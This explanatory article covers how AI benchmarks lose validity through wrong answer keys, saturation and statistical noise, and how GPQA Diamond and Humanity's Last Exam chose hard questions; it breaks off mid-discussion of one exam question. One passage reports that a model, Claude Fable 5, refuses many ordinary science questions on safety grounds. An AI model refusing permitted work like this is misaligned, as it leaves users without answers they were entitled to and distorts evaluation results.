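# Making AI benchmarks harder without making their answers wrong

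## What a hard benchmark is for and what makes its score valid

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI models. It has four parts: items, an answer key, a grader, and a score. The items are the individual questions or tasks, each with everything an evaluator needs to score it. The answer key holds the answers that the benchmark treats as correct. The grader is the procedure that marks a response right or wrong. It may compare two strings of text, run software tests on the model's code, use a second model to judge the response, or run a mathematical proof through a checking program. The score is usually the percentage of items marked right. GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, is one of the simplest benchmarks. A model reads a short word problem and writes an answer, and the grader checks whether the answer matches the key exactly.

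A benchmark stops being informative when every leading model answers nearly every question correctly. Its scores can no longer help a buyer choose between models or show a researcher whether a new training method worked. People who build frontier benchmarks, which test the strongest current models, therefore look for questions those models still get wrong. A question counts as hard if it is hard for models, even if an ordinary person would find it easy.

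### Who relies on the scores

AI laboratories use benchmark scores to advertise their models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company reported that it outscored competing models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on all benchmarks, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Customers also rely on these scores, and Ganhotra complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) that companies choose coding tools by scores from leaderboards that often do not deserve their trust. *More than Marketing?* (2024) reports on interviews with 19 practitioners in academia, policy and industry. Those making product or policy decisions often found existing benchmarks insufficient, so they built internal tests or evaluated the models some other way.

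Governments use benchmarks to judge how advanced rival countries' AI is. In the spring of 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro through nine benchmarks and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model performed about as well as American models that were only two months old. CAISI's figure is probably the better one, because it committed to its list of tests in advance and included some that are not public, but much of the six-month difference seems to come from which tests each side chose. In a later assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, CAISI estimated overall cyber capability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and reported a wider margin of uncertainty for that reason. With 41 tasks, grading one task wrongly moves the score by 2.4 percentage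 points.

Under *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a general-purpose model is classified as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and benchmarks are among the tools for judging whether it does. The law also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. One proposal in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* is to identify high-impact models by reducing scores from a diverse set of existing benchmarks to a simple measure of capability.

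AI companies also use benchmarks in their safety frameworks, the rulebooks that tie dangerous capabilities to precautions. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold in its framework for the automation of AI research. The framework also required a set of dangerous-capability evaluations, which Anthropic describes in the system card, the safety document that accompanies the model. A wrong answer key mostly marks good answers as bad, so it makes a model look weaker than it is. A buyer can tolerate that error, but someone who relies on a low score to rule out a dangerous capability could miss one that the model has.

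### Validity, and three ways to lose it

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. The idea comes from testing people. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, from three American professional bodies (AERA, APA and NCME), ties validity to a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use, and describes it as a mistake to speak of a test's validity without specifying them. A mathematics exam may be good evidence for placing a pupil in next year's course but poor evidence about the pupil's teacher.

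For AI models, the conclusion is usually about an ability, such as mathematical reasoning. Social scientists call this a construct, a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains. A benchmark provides only indirect evidence of it. One way to check this evidence is to see whether several benchmarks of the same construct give similar results, and whether they agree with each other more than with benchmarks of something else.

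As an invented example of how the evidence can fail, suppose a benchmark is meant to measure arithmetical reasoning and includes the question "A train leaves at 23:40 and arrives at 01:15. How many minutes does the journey take?" The answer is 95 minutes, with 20 before midnight and 75 after.

The answer key may be wrong, for example because its author worked out one hour and thirty-five minutes but typed 135 instead of 95. The grader then fails every model that answers correctly and would pass one that made the same mistake. Correct answers can also fail for other reasons. The grader may reject "95 minutes" because the key has only "95", or the question may have more than one defensible answer. For example, if the train crosses from Portugal into Spain, where clocks run an hour ahead, the journey takes 35 minutes. An item is faulty if its key is wrong, its question is ambiguous or unsolvable,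 or its grader rejects correct work. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) gives much the same list and adds items that draw on a skill other than the one they are meant to test.

That last defect can occur even when the key is correct. Suppose the item demands the answer in the notation that computers use for durations, where 95 minutes is written "PT1H35M". A model that does the sum correctly but doesn't know the notation fails, so the score partly measures familiarity with the notation. The score can also overstate a model's ability, since a model that saw this question in its training data can answer 95 without doing any arithmetic. A set of items can also be too narrow for its label, for example if every item is about trains but the set is labelled as a test of arithmetical reasoning in general.

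Finally, the item may be correct and fair but useless for comparing models. Any current frontier model can work out a train journey, so they would all get close to full marks on a hundred such questions, which is called saturation. Questions so hard that every model scores near zero don't separate the models either, which is called a floor effect. In CAISI's tests, four models scored between 93% and 96% on PUMaC 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, and between 41% and 78% on PortBench, a private test of translating software between programming languages. Only the PortBench scores help much in judging which of the four is stronger. The mathematics scores are still good evidence that all four can solve problems of that kind, so it matters to name the conclusion before calling a score valid or invalid.

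The remedies differ as well. A builder can correct or delete an item with a wrong answer key. If the benchmark measures the wrong skill, the builder has to redesign the task. If the benchmark no longer separates the models, someone has to find harder questions, and wrong keys get in during that search.

### What benchmark builders leave out

The broadest evidence on how carefully benchmark builders attend to validity comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, November 2025). The study started with 46,114 articles, none later than 2024, from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, narrowed them further to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers checked those by hand and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially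 changed an old one. For each article, a reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about what ability the benchmark was supposed to measure, where its items came from, how it was scored and what the authors concluded.

The clearest gap was in statistics. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most of the others a reader cannot tell a small lead from luck. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and in 12.3% of cases all the items came from whatever dataset was readily available. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Most articles (78.2%) defined the ability being tested, but reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions, such as those of "harmlessness", to be contested.

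Some of these percentages are uncertain. To check their consistency, Bean and colleagues had two reviewers independently code 46 of the articles, and the pair gave the same answer 68.1% of the time on average. They agreed in only 53.7% of cases on whether an article defined the ability it tested. The study corrects for chance with a kappa statistic, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the agreement rate minus one, so coin-flipping gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. The kappa for this question was 0.07. The popular accounts are even less precise. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) and *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, both put the share without a clear definition at about half, which fits the paper only if a contested definition counts as an unclear one. The figure for statistics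 is probably more reliable, because a reviewer only has to look for error bars or a statistical test. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it stops before Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions from 2025.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a checklist. Builders should define the ability precisely and measure any components separately. They should measure only that ability, either testing other skills, such as output formatting, separately or designing the benchmark so that it doesn't require them. The items should represent the whole range of the task, and builders who reuse an older dataset should report its strengths and weaknesses. They should prepare for contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or solutions in a model's training data, for instance by keeping some items private. They should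 also compare models with proper statistics, analyse the models' errors, and argue explicitly why the score should count as evidence of the ability.

The study uses GSM8K as an example and finds it generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but advises more care in extending the result to "logical reasoning". The benchmark's builders wrote the problems from scratch, had people check them before release, and reported results over several runs, but they did no error analysis. Bean and colleagues would also have liked a private set of items, because other researchers later found that models did markedly worse on fresh questions of the same kind, which suggests that the originals had leaked into training data.

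The review doesn't establish how many answer keys are wrong, because the reviewers coded what each article reported about its benchmark and did not re-solve the items. The checklist includes verifying the quality of all items. The advice on error analysis is probably the most relevant, because it involves checking whether models fail because they lack the ability or for some unrelated reason, and a wrong key is one such reason.

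This is the central problem in building a hard benchmark. Builders usually recognise a difficult question by the fact that models get it wrong, but models also appear to get a question wrong when its answer key is wrong. With 135 in the key, every strong model would be marked wrong on the train question, and a builder looking for hard items would be inclined to keep it. This happens in practice. *MMGist* (2026) tested 12 models on 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks of image understanding. No model got credit on 695 of the items, and a manual check found that 27.8% of those, or roughly 190, were defective. Most of the 695 survived the check, so failure by every model is still some evidence of difficulty. It can also be strong evidence of a bad key when the models agree on an answer. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang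 Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Of the 69 questions in dispute, 63 had a wrong key, and in 61 cases the models' shared answer was correct.

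## Checking whether a benchmark still separates the strongest models

Before anyone pays experts to write harder questions, it is worth checking that the existing benchmark no longer separates the strongest models. This involves measuring the spread of scores among the best models, then working out how much of that spread could be luck, and finally estimating how many items are faulty, because faulty items limit how high any model can score. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is a good benchmark to try this on.

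### The spread of the top scores

Vals AI, a benchmarking company independent of the AI laboratories, has tested 138 model versions on these questions. In its *GPQA Diamond* table of 1 September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is first with 95.45% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 is seventeenth with 92.42%. Seventeen models from eight developers are therefore within about three percentage points of each other. The order is also odd, because the leader dates from February yet ranks above Claude Fable 5, which came out in June. On the broader index that Artificial Analysis (2026), another benchmarking company, published the same week, Anthropic and OpenAI lead, and Google, which develops Gemini, is only the seventh-ranked laboratory.

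GPQA Diamond still separates models further down the table. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 72% with its reasoning mode on, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 54%. The benchmark could still help someone choose between cheap models, so a benchmark is saturated only relative to a particular group of models.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated only if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark allows. If the top models score about the same but well below that maximum, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated. In that case, the models may share a weakness that a later model will overcome, or the benchmark may be too noisy to show real differences.

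This definition doesn't refer to human performance, which seems right. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, PhD-level experts score 65% on the questions. Models passed that score long ago, and the benchmark kept separating them for another thirty points.

### How much of a gap is luck

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from an endless pool of similar questions. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how large that difference typically is. For items marked simply right or wrong, with a score of a on n items, it is

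SE = √(a(1 − a)/n)

Roughly 95% of the time, a model's true score on the whole pool will be within about two standard errors of its measured score.

| Items | Score | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 95% | 1.5 points | ±3 points |
| 43 | 75% | 6.6 points | ±13 points |
| 2,500 | 50% | 1.0 point | ±2 points |

The first row corresponds to a leading model on GPQA Diamond. The last row has as many questions as the public part of Humanity's Last Exam, described in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many questions, which is expensive when experts write each one.

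The simplest way to estimate the standard error of the gap between two models is to square their standard errors, add them and take the square root. For the first and seventeenth models in the Vals AI table, this gives about 2.4 points. The gap between them is 3.0 points, or 1.3 standard errors, which is below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. On a small benchmark, even a much larger gap may not be significant. The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 13 points higher than GPT-5.5, which scored about 75%, on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. On 43 questions, a lead of that size would be 1.6 standard errors.

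The formula can also underestimate the standard error. It assumes that the questions are independent, but some benchmarks include several questions about the same passage or the same question in many languages. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times what the formula gives. According to a summary in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a 2026 paper by Messing found that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

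A model's score also depends on how testers run it, and standard errors don't account for this. Claude Fable 5 refuses many science questions on safety grounds, and Vals AI let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer those instead. Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond this way. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that counting the refusals as failures lowers the score to 55.56%. The older model's answers account for the difference of almost 38 points.

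### Comparing models question by question

When two models have answered the same questions, comparing their results question by question is better than treating their scores as separate samples. Suppose model A misses 9 of 198 questions and model B misses 17, for scores of 95.5% and 91.4%. Treated as separate samples, the scores differ by 4.0 points with a standard error of 2.5, so the difference could easily be luck.

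Now suppose that both models miss the same 8 questions, A alone misses one more, and B alone misses nine more. A does better on nine of the ten questions where the models differ. The other 188 give no evidence about which model is stronger, because both models get them right or both get them wrong. If d is the share of questions on which the models differ and D is the gap between their scores, the standard error of the gap is √((d − D²)/n). Here it is 1.6 points, so the same gap of 4.0 points is now 2.6 standard errors and probably real.

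Miller attributes the gain to correlation between the two models' scores. If the models tend to miss the same questions, an unusually hard sample of questions lowers both scores, and most of that effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The effect of a wrong answer key also cancels when both models are marked wrong on the affected questions.

Some noise remains because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Testers can reduce it by averaging several answers to each question. In one of Miller's worked examples, where difficulty is spread evenly over the questions, four answers per question halve the variance of a single model's score (the square of its standard error). Even unlimited repetition would cut the variance by no more than two-thirds, since the rest comes from the choice of questions. Pairing removes much of that remaining noise, so the two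 techniques work well together. For benchmarks the size of *HumanEval*, which has 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of about 4 points for a paired comparison and 1 to 2 points when answers are also averaged.

A paired comparison needs each model's result on every question, but a leaderboard usually shows only totals. The error bar for a paired comparison also applies to a specific pair of models, so a leaderboard with one error bar per model can't show it. Seventeen models that look tied on totals may not all be tied in a paired comparison. A paired comparison is worth trying before retiring a benchmark, because it costs far less than writing new questions.

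### Sixty benchmarks on one index

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation across 60 text-only benchmarks, drawn mostly from the evaluation reports of major AI developers and from highly cited papers. For each benchmark, they took the top five models' scores and recorded 14 properties that might affect saturation, such as age, number of items, answer format, who wrote the questions, and whether the test data were public.

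The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models divided by the standard error of that gap. It equals 1 when the five models are tied and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, including 14 at 0.9 or above.

The "nearly half" result depends heavily on one choice in the formula. Benchmarks vary from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, so Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of items with its square root to stop the largest from dominating. A benchmark of 198 items is then treated as if it had 14, which makes the standard error almost four times as large. If the top model scores 95% and the fifth scores 89% on 198 items, the index is 0.71, which counts as high saturation, even though the two scores differ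 significantly by the ordinary formula. For GPQA Diamond, the top five scores in the Vals AI table give an index of 0.97 with the square root and 0.64 without it.

The paper's sensitivity check also supports trusting the ranking more than the count. When the researchers used the full number of items, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% kept the same category among the index's five. The count also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because the researchers used the best observed score as the ceiling, and the best models are always close to it.

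Saturation rose modestly with age, from 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous two years to 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant on its own. In a regression that included the properties together, age and the number of items had the most consistent effects. The result for size is partly built into the index, since more items mean a smaller standard error and so a lower value. Adding items is still useful because it helps to tell models apart.

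The paper concludes that expert curation slows saturation and that hiding the test data does not. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age. However, the groups differed considerably in age, and crowdsourced benchmarks tended to be older, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the experts. The evidence on hidden data is weaker still, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, enough to reveal a very large benefit but not a moderate one. Private test sets also guard against contamination, and in September 2026 Artificial Analysis doubled their weight in its index to 40% to make the index harder to game.

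Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented quality problems, a broad category that includes wrong answers, ambiguous questions and contamination. These benchmarks were more saturated than the rest, but they were also about 20 months older on average, so people may have had longer to find their faults.

### The ceiling that faulty items set

None of this gives the highest score that a model could reach. For that, the items have to be divided into sound and faulty ones. Let e be the share of faulty items, p the model's accuracy on the sound items, and m the rate at which its answers match the key on the faulty ones. The observed score A is then

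A = (1 − e)p + em

In the expected score, p(1 − e) + em, the first term comes from sound items and the second from matching wrong answers in the key. A fully capable model has p = 1, so the ceiling is 1 − e + em. If 20% of the items are faulty and the model matches the key on 5% of those, the ceiling is 0.80 + 0.01, or 81%. Models scoring 80% on such a benchmark would be only one point below the ceiling, although they would appear to have 20 points left to gain.

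Solving for p turns a reported score into an estimate of real accuracy:

p = (A − em)/(1 − e)

If a model scores 60% on a benchmark where 18% of the items are faulty, and it is marked correct on 5% of those faulty items, its accuracy on the sound items is (0.60 − 0.18 × 0.05)/0.82, or about 72%. The accuracy of this correction depends on how well the share of faulty items is known. If that share could be anywhere from 10% to 25%, the same score implies an accuracy of between 66% and 78%.

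Faulty items also shrink the gaps between models. If two models score the same on the faulty items, the difference between their overall scores is (1 − e) times the difference in their real accuracy, where e is the share of items that are faulty. With 20% of items faulty, a real lead of five points appears as four.

The value of m depends on the fault and the question format. If the key is wrong and the answer is a number or a phrase, m should be close to zero, because many other answers are possible. If a multiple-choice question has four options and none is correct, guessing gives an m of 25%. If the fault is an obvious misprint that misleads no one, m may be close to 100%, and the item does little harm.

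When models score near the maximum on a benchmark, faulty items can account for most of their remaining failures. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes a manual check of every error that leading models made on a group of mostly simple benchmarks. On most of the original benchmarks, wrong labels or bad questions caused most of the apparent errors. After the researchers cleaned the data, almost every model still made a few genuine mistakes on almost every benchmark. A benchmark that looks saturated may therefore still be useful once corrected, at least for testing whether models are reliable on easy tasks.

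### How much room is left on GPQA Diamond

One of the makers of GPQA discussed its errors in a blog post hosted by NYU. On the full question set, expert validators agreed with the answer key 65% of the time. In a quarter of the cases where they disagreed, their comments showed that they had made a mistake, which raises the estimate of sound questions to 74%. The Diamond questions are those on which the validators agreed with the key or had clearly made a mistake, so the share of sound questions there should be between 74% and 100%. The writer guessed that it is near the top of that range but had no measurement to support this.

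The models' scores now considerably narrow the range of estimates for how many questions are faulty. The best result from Artificial Analysis is 96.3%, by GPT-6 Astra. If 26% of the questions were faulty, a model that got all the others right would have to match the key on 86% of the faulty ones to score that high. If it could only guess among four options on faulty questions, at most 5% of all the questions, or about ten, could be faulty.

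Two other estimates are consistent with this. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of solutions with annotated errors, new experts marked 7 of the 198 Diamond questions as unreliable because they disagreed with the question writers. For several of the seven, one of the original validators had already expressed doubt. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for questions that weaker models answer almost at random while stronger models agree on an answer that differs from the key, and flagged 6 of 165. This evidence is weaker because GPQA's writers designed the wrong options to be tempting, and strong models may simply be choosing one of them.

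If seven questions are faulty, the ceiling is 96.5% for a model that never matches a faulty answer key and 97.3% for one that guesses on those questions. GPT-6 Astra scores within about a point of either figure. It misses roughly seven questions, though these may not be the seven that the experts marked. Even if every answer key were correct, a future model could gain at most 3.7 points, which is barely detectable with 198 questions. On any of these assumptions, the benchmark is saturated for the strongest models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called it "clearly saturated" in May. By September, Vals AI had stopped running it on new models and Artificial Analysis had dropped it from its index.

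When a model scores well above the supposed ceiling, the most likely explanation is often that the estimate of faulty items was too high, for instance because it counted the validators' own mistakes as faults in the questions. That seems to have happened with the 74% figure. The model may also have become good at predicting what the question writer had in mind, a possibility raised in the NYU post. For example, one GPQA question about quantum states was badly worded and had a wrong coefficient, but a physicist could still work out which option the writer intended. This is a real skill, though not the one the benchmark is meant to measure.

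The answer key may also have been in the model's training data. Items with wrong answers in the key can help detect this, because a model that works out its own answers is unlikely to reproduce an arbitrary wrong one. If it does so repeatedly, especially on free-text questions, contamination is a likely explanation.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Newer benchmarks replace saturated ones, but older models may never have been tested on the new ones, so old and new models often have no informative score in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, links benchmarks through the models that have been tested on more than one of them. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks and gives a model a higher value for doing better on harder ones.

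The method comes from educational testing, where pupils who sat different exams also have to be compared. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, but to go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar strength more sharply, over a narrower range of capability. The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

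The same curve shows why saturated benchmarks contribute so little. An extra point of capability raises the expected score in proportion to a(1 − a), where a is the current score. At 95% the rise is about a fifth as large as at 50%, and random error can easily hide it. Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

The index gives each model a single number, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at programming can score the same as one with the opposite strengths. Its formula also has no term for faulty items and assumes that a strong enough model will approach 100% on every benchmark. A benchmark with a ceiling of 81% would therefore tend to lower the estimates for the strongest models, although their scores on other benchmarks would partly offset this. Errors at the top of the scale matter more because *A Rosetta Stone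 for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also uses the scale to forecast capabilities and look for sudden accelerations in progress.

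## Choosing a standard of difficulty and getting the questions written

Once a benchmark is saturated, its replacement has to be harder, and the builders need to decide who should find it hard. GPQA looked for questions that skilled people outside the field get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam looked for questions that current AI models get wrong. Other builders ask experts to rate each question's difficulty.

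A builder who selects questions that people or models fail also needs another way to check the answer key. If the key gives 135 for the train question, the question looks hard for both people and models, because both answer 95 and are marked wrong. An expert who rates the question's difficulty will call it easy, whatever the key contains.

### GPQA: outsiders fail and experts agree

Eight researchers from New York University and Anthropic built GPQA in 2023 and checked its answer key by having other experts answer the questions. An expert in biology, physics or chemistry wrote each question, and another expert in the same field tried to answer it. The writer could then revise the question once before a third expert tried it. Three skilled non-experts also attempted each question, with unrestricted access to the web. They averaged more than 35 minutes per question and could earn large bonuses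 for correct answers. LabIndex, a website that catalogues AI benchmarks, lists their accuracy as 34%, whereas guessing among the four options would give 25%.

The project cost about $120,000. Its makers estimated that each question took 30 minutes to write, 15 minutes for each of the two expert checks and 20 minutes for each of the three non-expert attempts, at almost $100 an hour. That comes to two hours, or about $200, per question. Half of that time went on showing that non-experts fail, and only a quarter on checking the answers.

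A question entered the Diamond subset if both experts matched the key and no more than one of the three non-experts got it right. When three people guess among four options, one lucky guess is common, but two or more of them will be right only about 16% of the time. The makers also let a question in if one expert matched the key and the other had clearly made a mistake. LabIndex reports expert accuracy of 81.3% on Diamond, so a fair number of questions must have entered through this exception.

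Requiring two experts to agree with the answer key helps keep wrong answers out of it, because two people who work out their own answers are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose that the key is wrong on 200 of 1,000 questions, and that each expert matches it on 15% of those 200 and 80% of the rest. Both experts will match the key on 512 of the 800 questions where it is right and on 4 or 5 of the 200 where it is wrong. Keeping only the questions that both experts match reduces the share with a wrong key from 20% to less than 1%.

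The calculation assumes that the experts make their mistakes independently. If a question plays on a misconception that is common in the field, the writer and both validators may all share it. If both experts matched the wrong key on 20% of the faulty questions, about 7% of the accepted questions would be faulty. The real figure for Diamond may be between these two estimates, since the experts for *FindTheFlaws* found 7 doubtful questions among its 198. Diamond's makers had guessed that almost all of its answers were objectively right, but they knew why some faults had survived. For example, the expert who noticed the problem with the badly worded question about quantum states saw the question only after the single round of revision.

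The rule that provides this protection also discards many good questions, 288 of them in the example. These are probably harder than average because at least one expert got each of them wrong. The rule therefore limits difficulty to what another specialist can manage in a short sitting. That limit matters more now than it did in 2023. Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that the usual recipe, text-only, easily graded tasks that experts can do in several hours, is obsolete for testing reasoning.

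*GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* argues that choosing questions generalists can't solve makes GPQA a test of highly specific expertise, so a high score doesn't show that a model reasons better than people.

A single question can require both expertise and reasoning. One example on Vals AI's page gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which energy difference would let a physicist tell them apart. Anyone who knows the uncertainty relation can answer with one line of arithmetic, but others may not know what to search for. The non-experts' failure shows that such a question needs specialist knowledge, but not how much reasoning it needs.

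### Asking experts how hard a question is

Experts can judge a question's difficulty separately from its correctness. For *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test of knowledge of the Islamic scholarly tradition, AI tools drafted questions and experts decided which to keep. The experts checked that each question's demands matched its beginner, intermediate or advanced tier. They also checked that the answer could be traced to the assigned source and that only one answer was correct. Scholars in this tradition legitimately disagree, so a question may have to name the school or scholar whose position it asks for.

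Under this standard, a wrong answer key doesn't make a question rate as harder, but the rating doesn't reveal the error either. A reviewer can see that a question is advanced without solving it, so only the separate check on the answer protects against a wrong key.

Ratings are unreliable because experts are poor at predicting which questions will be hard for models. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that the models of 2024 would fail, and only about 13,000, or roughly one in five, succeeded. A builder who relied on ratings alone could easily pay for a benchmark that is already saturated when it is released.

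### Humanity's Last Exam: current models fail

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, and the data company Scale AI invited experts in every field to send in questions by 1 November 2024. CAIS's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* asked for original questions that non-experts would find difficult and that a quick web search wouldn't answer. Other experts had to accept the answer, and the question had to include all necessary context. The organisers told authors to avoid trick questions and banned topics related to weapons. They strongly encouraged authors to have at least five years in a technical job or to be PhD students or above, because undergraduates' questions had tended to be too easy for the models.

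Each submission included an answer, a detailed solution, and the author's name and institution. The answer had to be either a short text that could be matched exactly or a choice among five or more options. According to *Some Notes on Humanity's Last Exam*, a contributor's account, the submission form then ran the question through GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1.

An exact-match question qualified only if every model failed it. For multiple-choice questions, the organisers allowed for lucky guesses, but they describe the allowance in two ways. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, their article in *Nature*, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, the preprint of that article, also give a rule that all but one model must answer incorrectly. These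 rules can conflict. If one of four models answers a five-option question correctly, their average is 25%, above the 20% expected from guessing, so the question passes the preprint's all-but-one rule but fails the article's rule.

The test was also noisy because models' answers vary from run to run. If four models each have an even chance of answering correctly, independently, all four will fail one time in sixteen. An author who made small changes to such a question and tried ten times would get it past all four models about half the time. The organisers encouraged authors to alter a question, for instance by changing the number of options, when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. On the finished exam, the four models scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 8.0% (o1), although the organisers had used them to screen the questions. The organisers attribute this partly to chance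 and warn that small gains near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

Human reviewers cut the roughly 13,000 questions that passed down to 6,000 candidates. Organisers and expert reviewers then approved the final questions. An early version of the preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), describes 3,000 questions, while the *Nature* article describes 2,500 public questions plus a private set for detecting models that have memorised the public ones.

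Some newer benchmarks use a less strict model test. For *SciDocBench* (2026), which tests the understanding of scientific documents, only one of four models has to fail a question. If the other three match the key, their agreement is some evidence that the key is right, and this evidence is missing when every model fails. The question's author must also record where in the document the answer is, and rerun all four models after any change to the question or key. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) describes a course in which students built a benchmark of search questions. Screening removed questions that a baseline model answered easily and those on which no model made a meaningful search attempt, since the latter might be ill-defined.

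### What the prizes rewarded

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam offered $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. They awarded these prizes based on their view of each question's quality and novelty. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, and those with more accepted questions would appear higher in the list. Only questions that the models could not answer qualified for either reward.

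An author can defeat the models by writing a question that needs deep knowledge. A question about an obscure fact may work just as well, and the organisers allowed trivia and local customs. One published example asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. A trick question can also work. Epoch AI notes that some models suggest walking to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned. An ambiguous question succeeds if the models choose a different reading from the author's, as with the train that may or may not cross a time zone. Finally, the author's answer may be wrong. All five kinds of question can pass the model test, because it checks only whether the models' responses differ from the answer key.

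| Why models or people fail | Non-experts fail, experts match the key | Models fail | Experts rate it hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep knowledge | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Obscure fact | Accepted if the experts know it | Accepted | Depends on the rater |
| Trick | Accepted if the experts see through it | Accepted | Often rejected |
| Ambiguity | Usually rejected | Accepted | Accepted if nobody tries to solve it |
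| Wrong key | Usually rejected | Accepted | Accepted if it looks hard and nobody checks the key |

All of this can happen without bad faith. An honest author might write ten questions, mistype the answer to one, and have only that one accepted because the models answer the other nine correctly. Deep questions also take more work to write than questions that are hard for other reasons, so an author who wants several accepted has a reason to write the other kinds.

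*Some Notes on Humanity's Last Exam* describes a strategy somewhere between testing depth and setting a trap. For one of two materials science questions, the contributor chose a topic on which the literature had contained false ideas that researchers later corrected, expecting this to make the question harder for models. Such a question can fairly test whether a model knows the current view, but it is risky because the writer and the reviewer may have read the same outdated papers as the model. This question did not make the final set, and the contributor doesn't know why.

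Phan and colleagues anticipated part of the problem, warning reviewers in their guidance that a question is not necessarily good just because it stumps models. The reviewers had to tell the five kinds of question apart themselves.

### The rarest noble gas in 2002

One question in the exam asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, "as a percentage of all terrestrial matter". The answer in the key is oganesson, element 118. Most chemists would probably say radon, a radioactive gas that occurs naturally in tiny amounts.

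The case for the key starts with oganesson's position in group 18, the noble gas column, below radon. A Russian and American team first observed its decay in 2002, when they detected one or two atoms. If oganesson counts as a noble gas and those atoms count as terrestrial matter, no other element in the column is nearly as rare. The date suggests that the author had a newly made element in mind.

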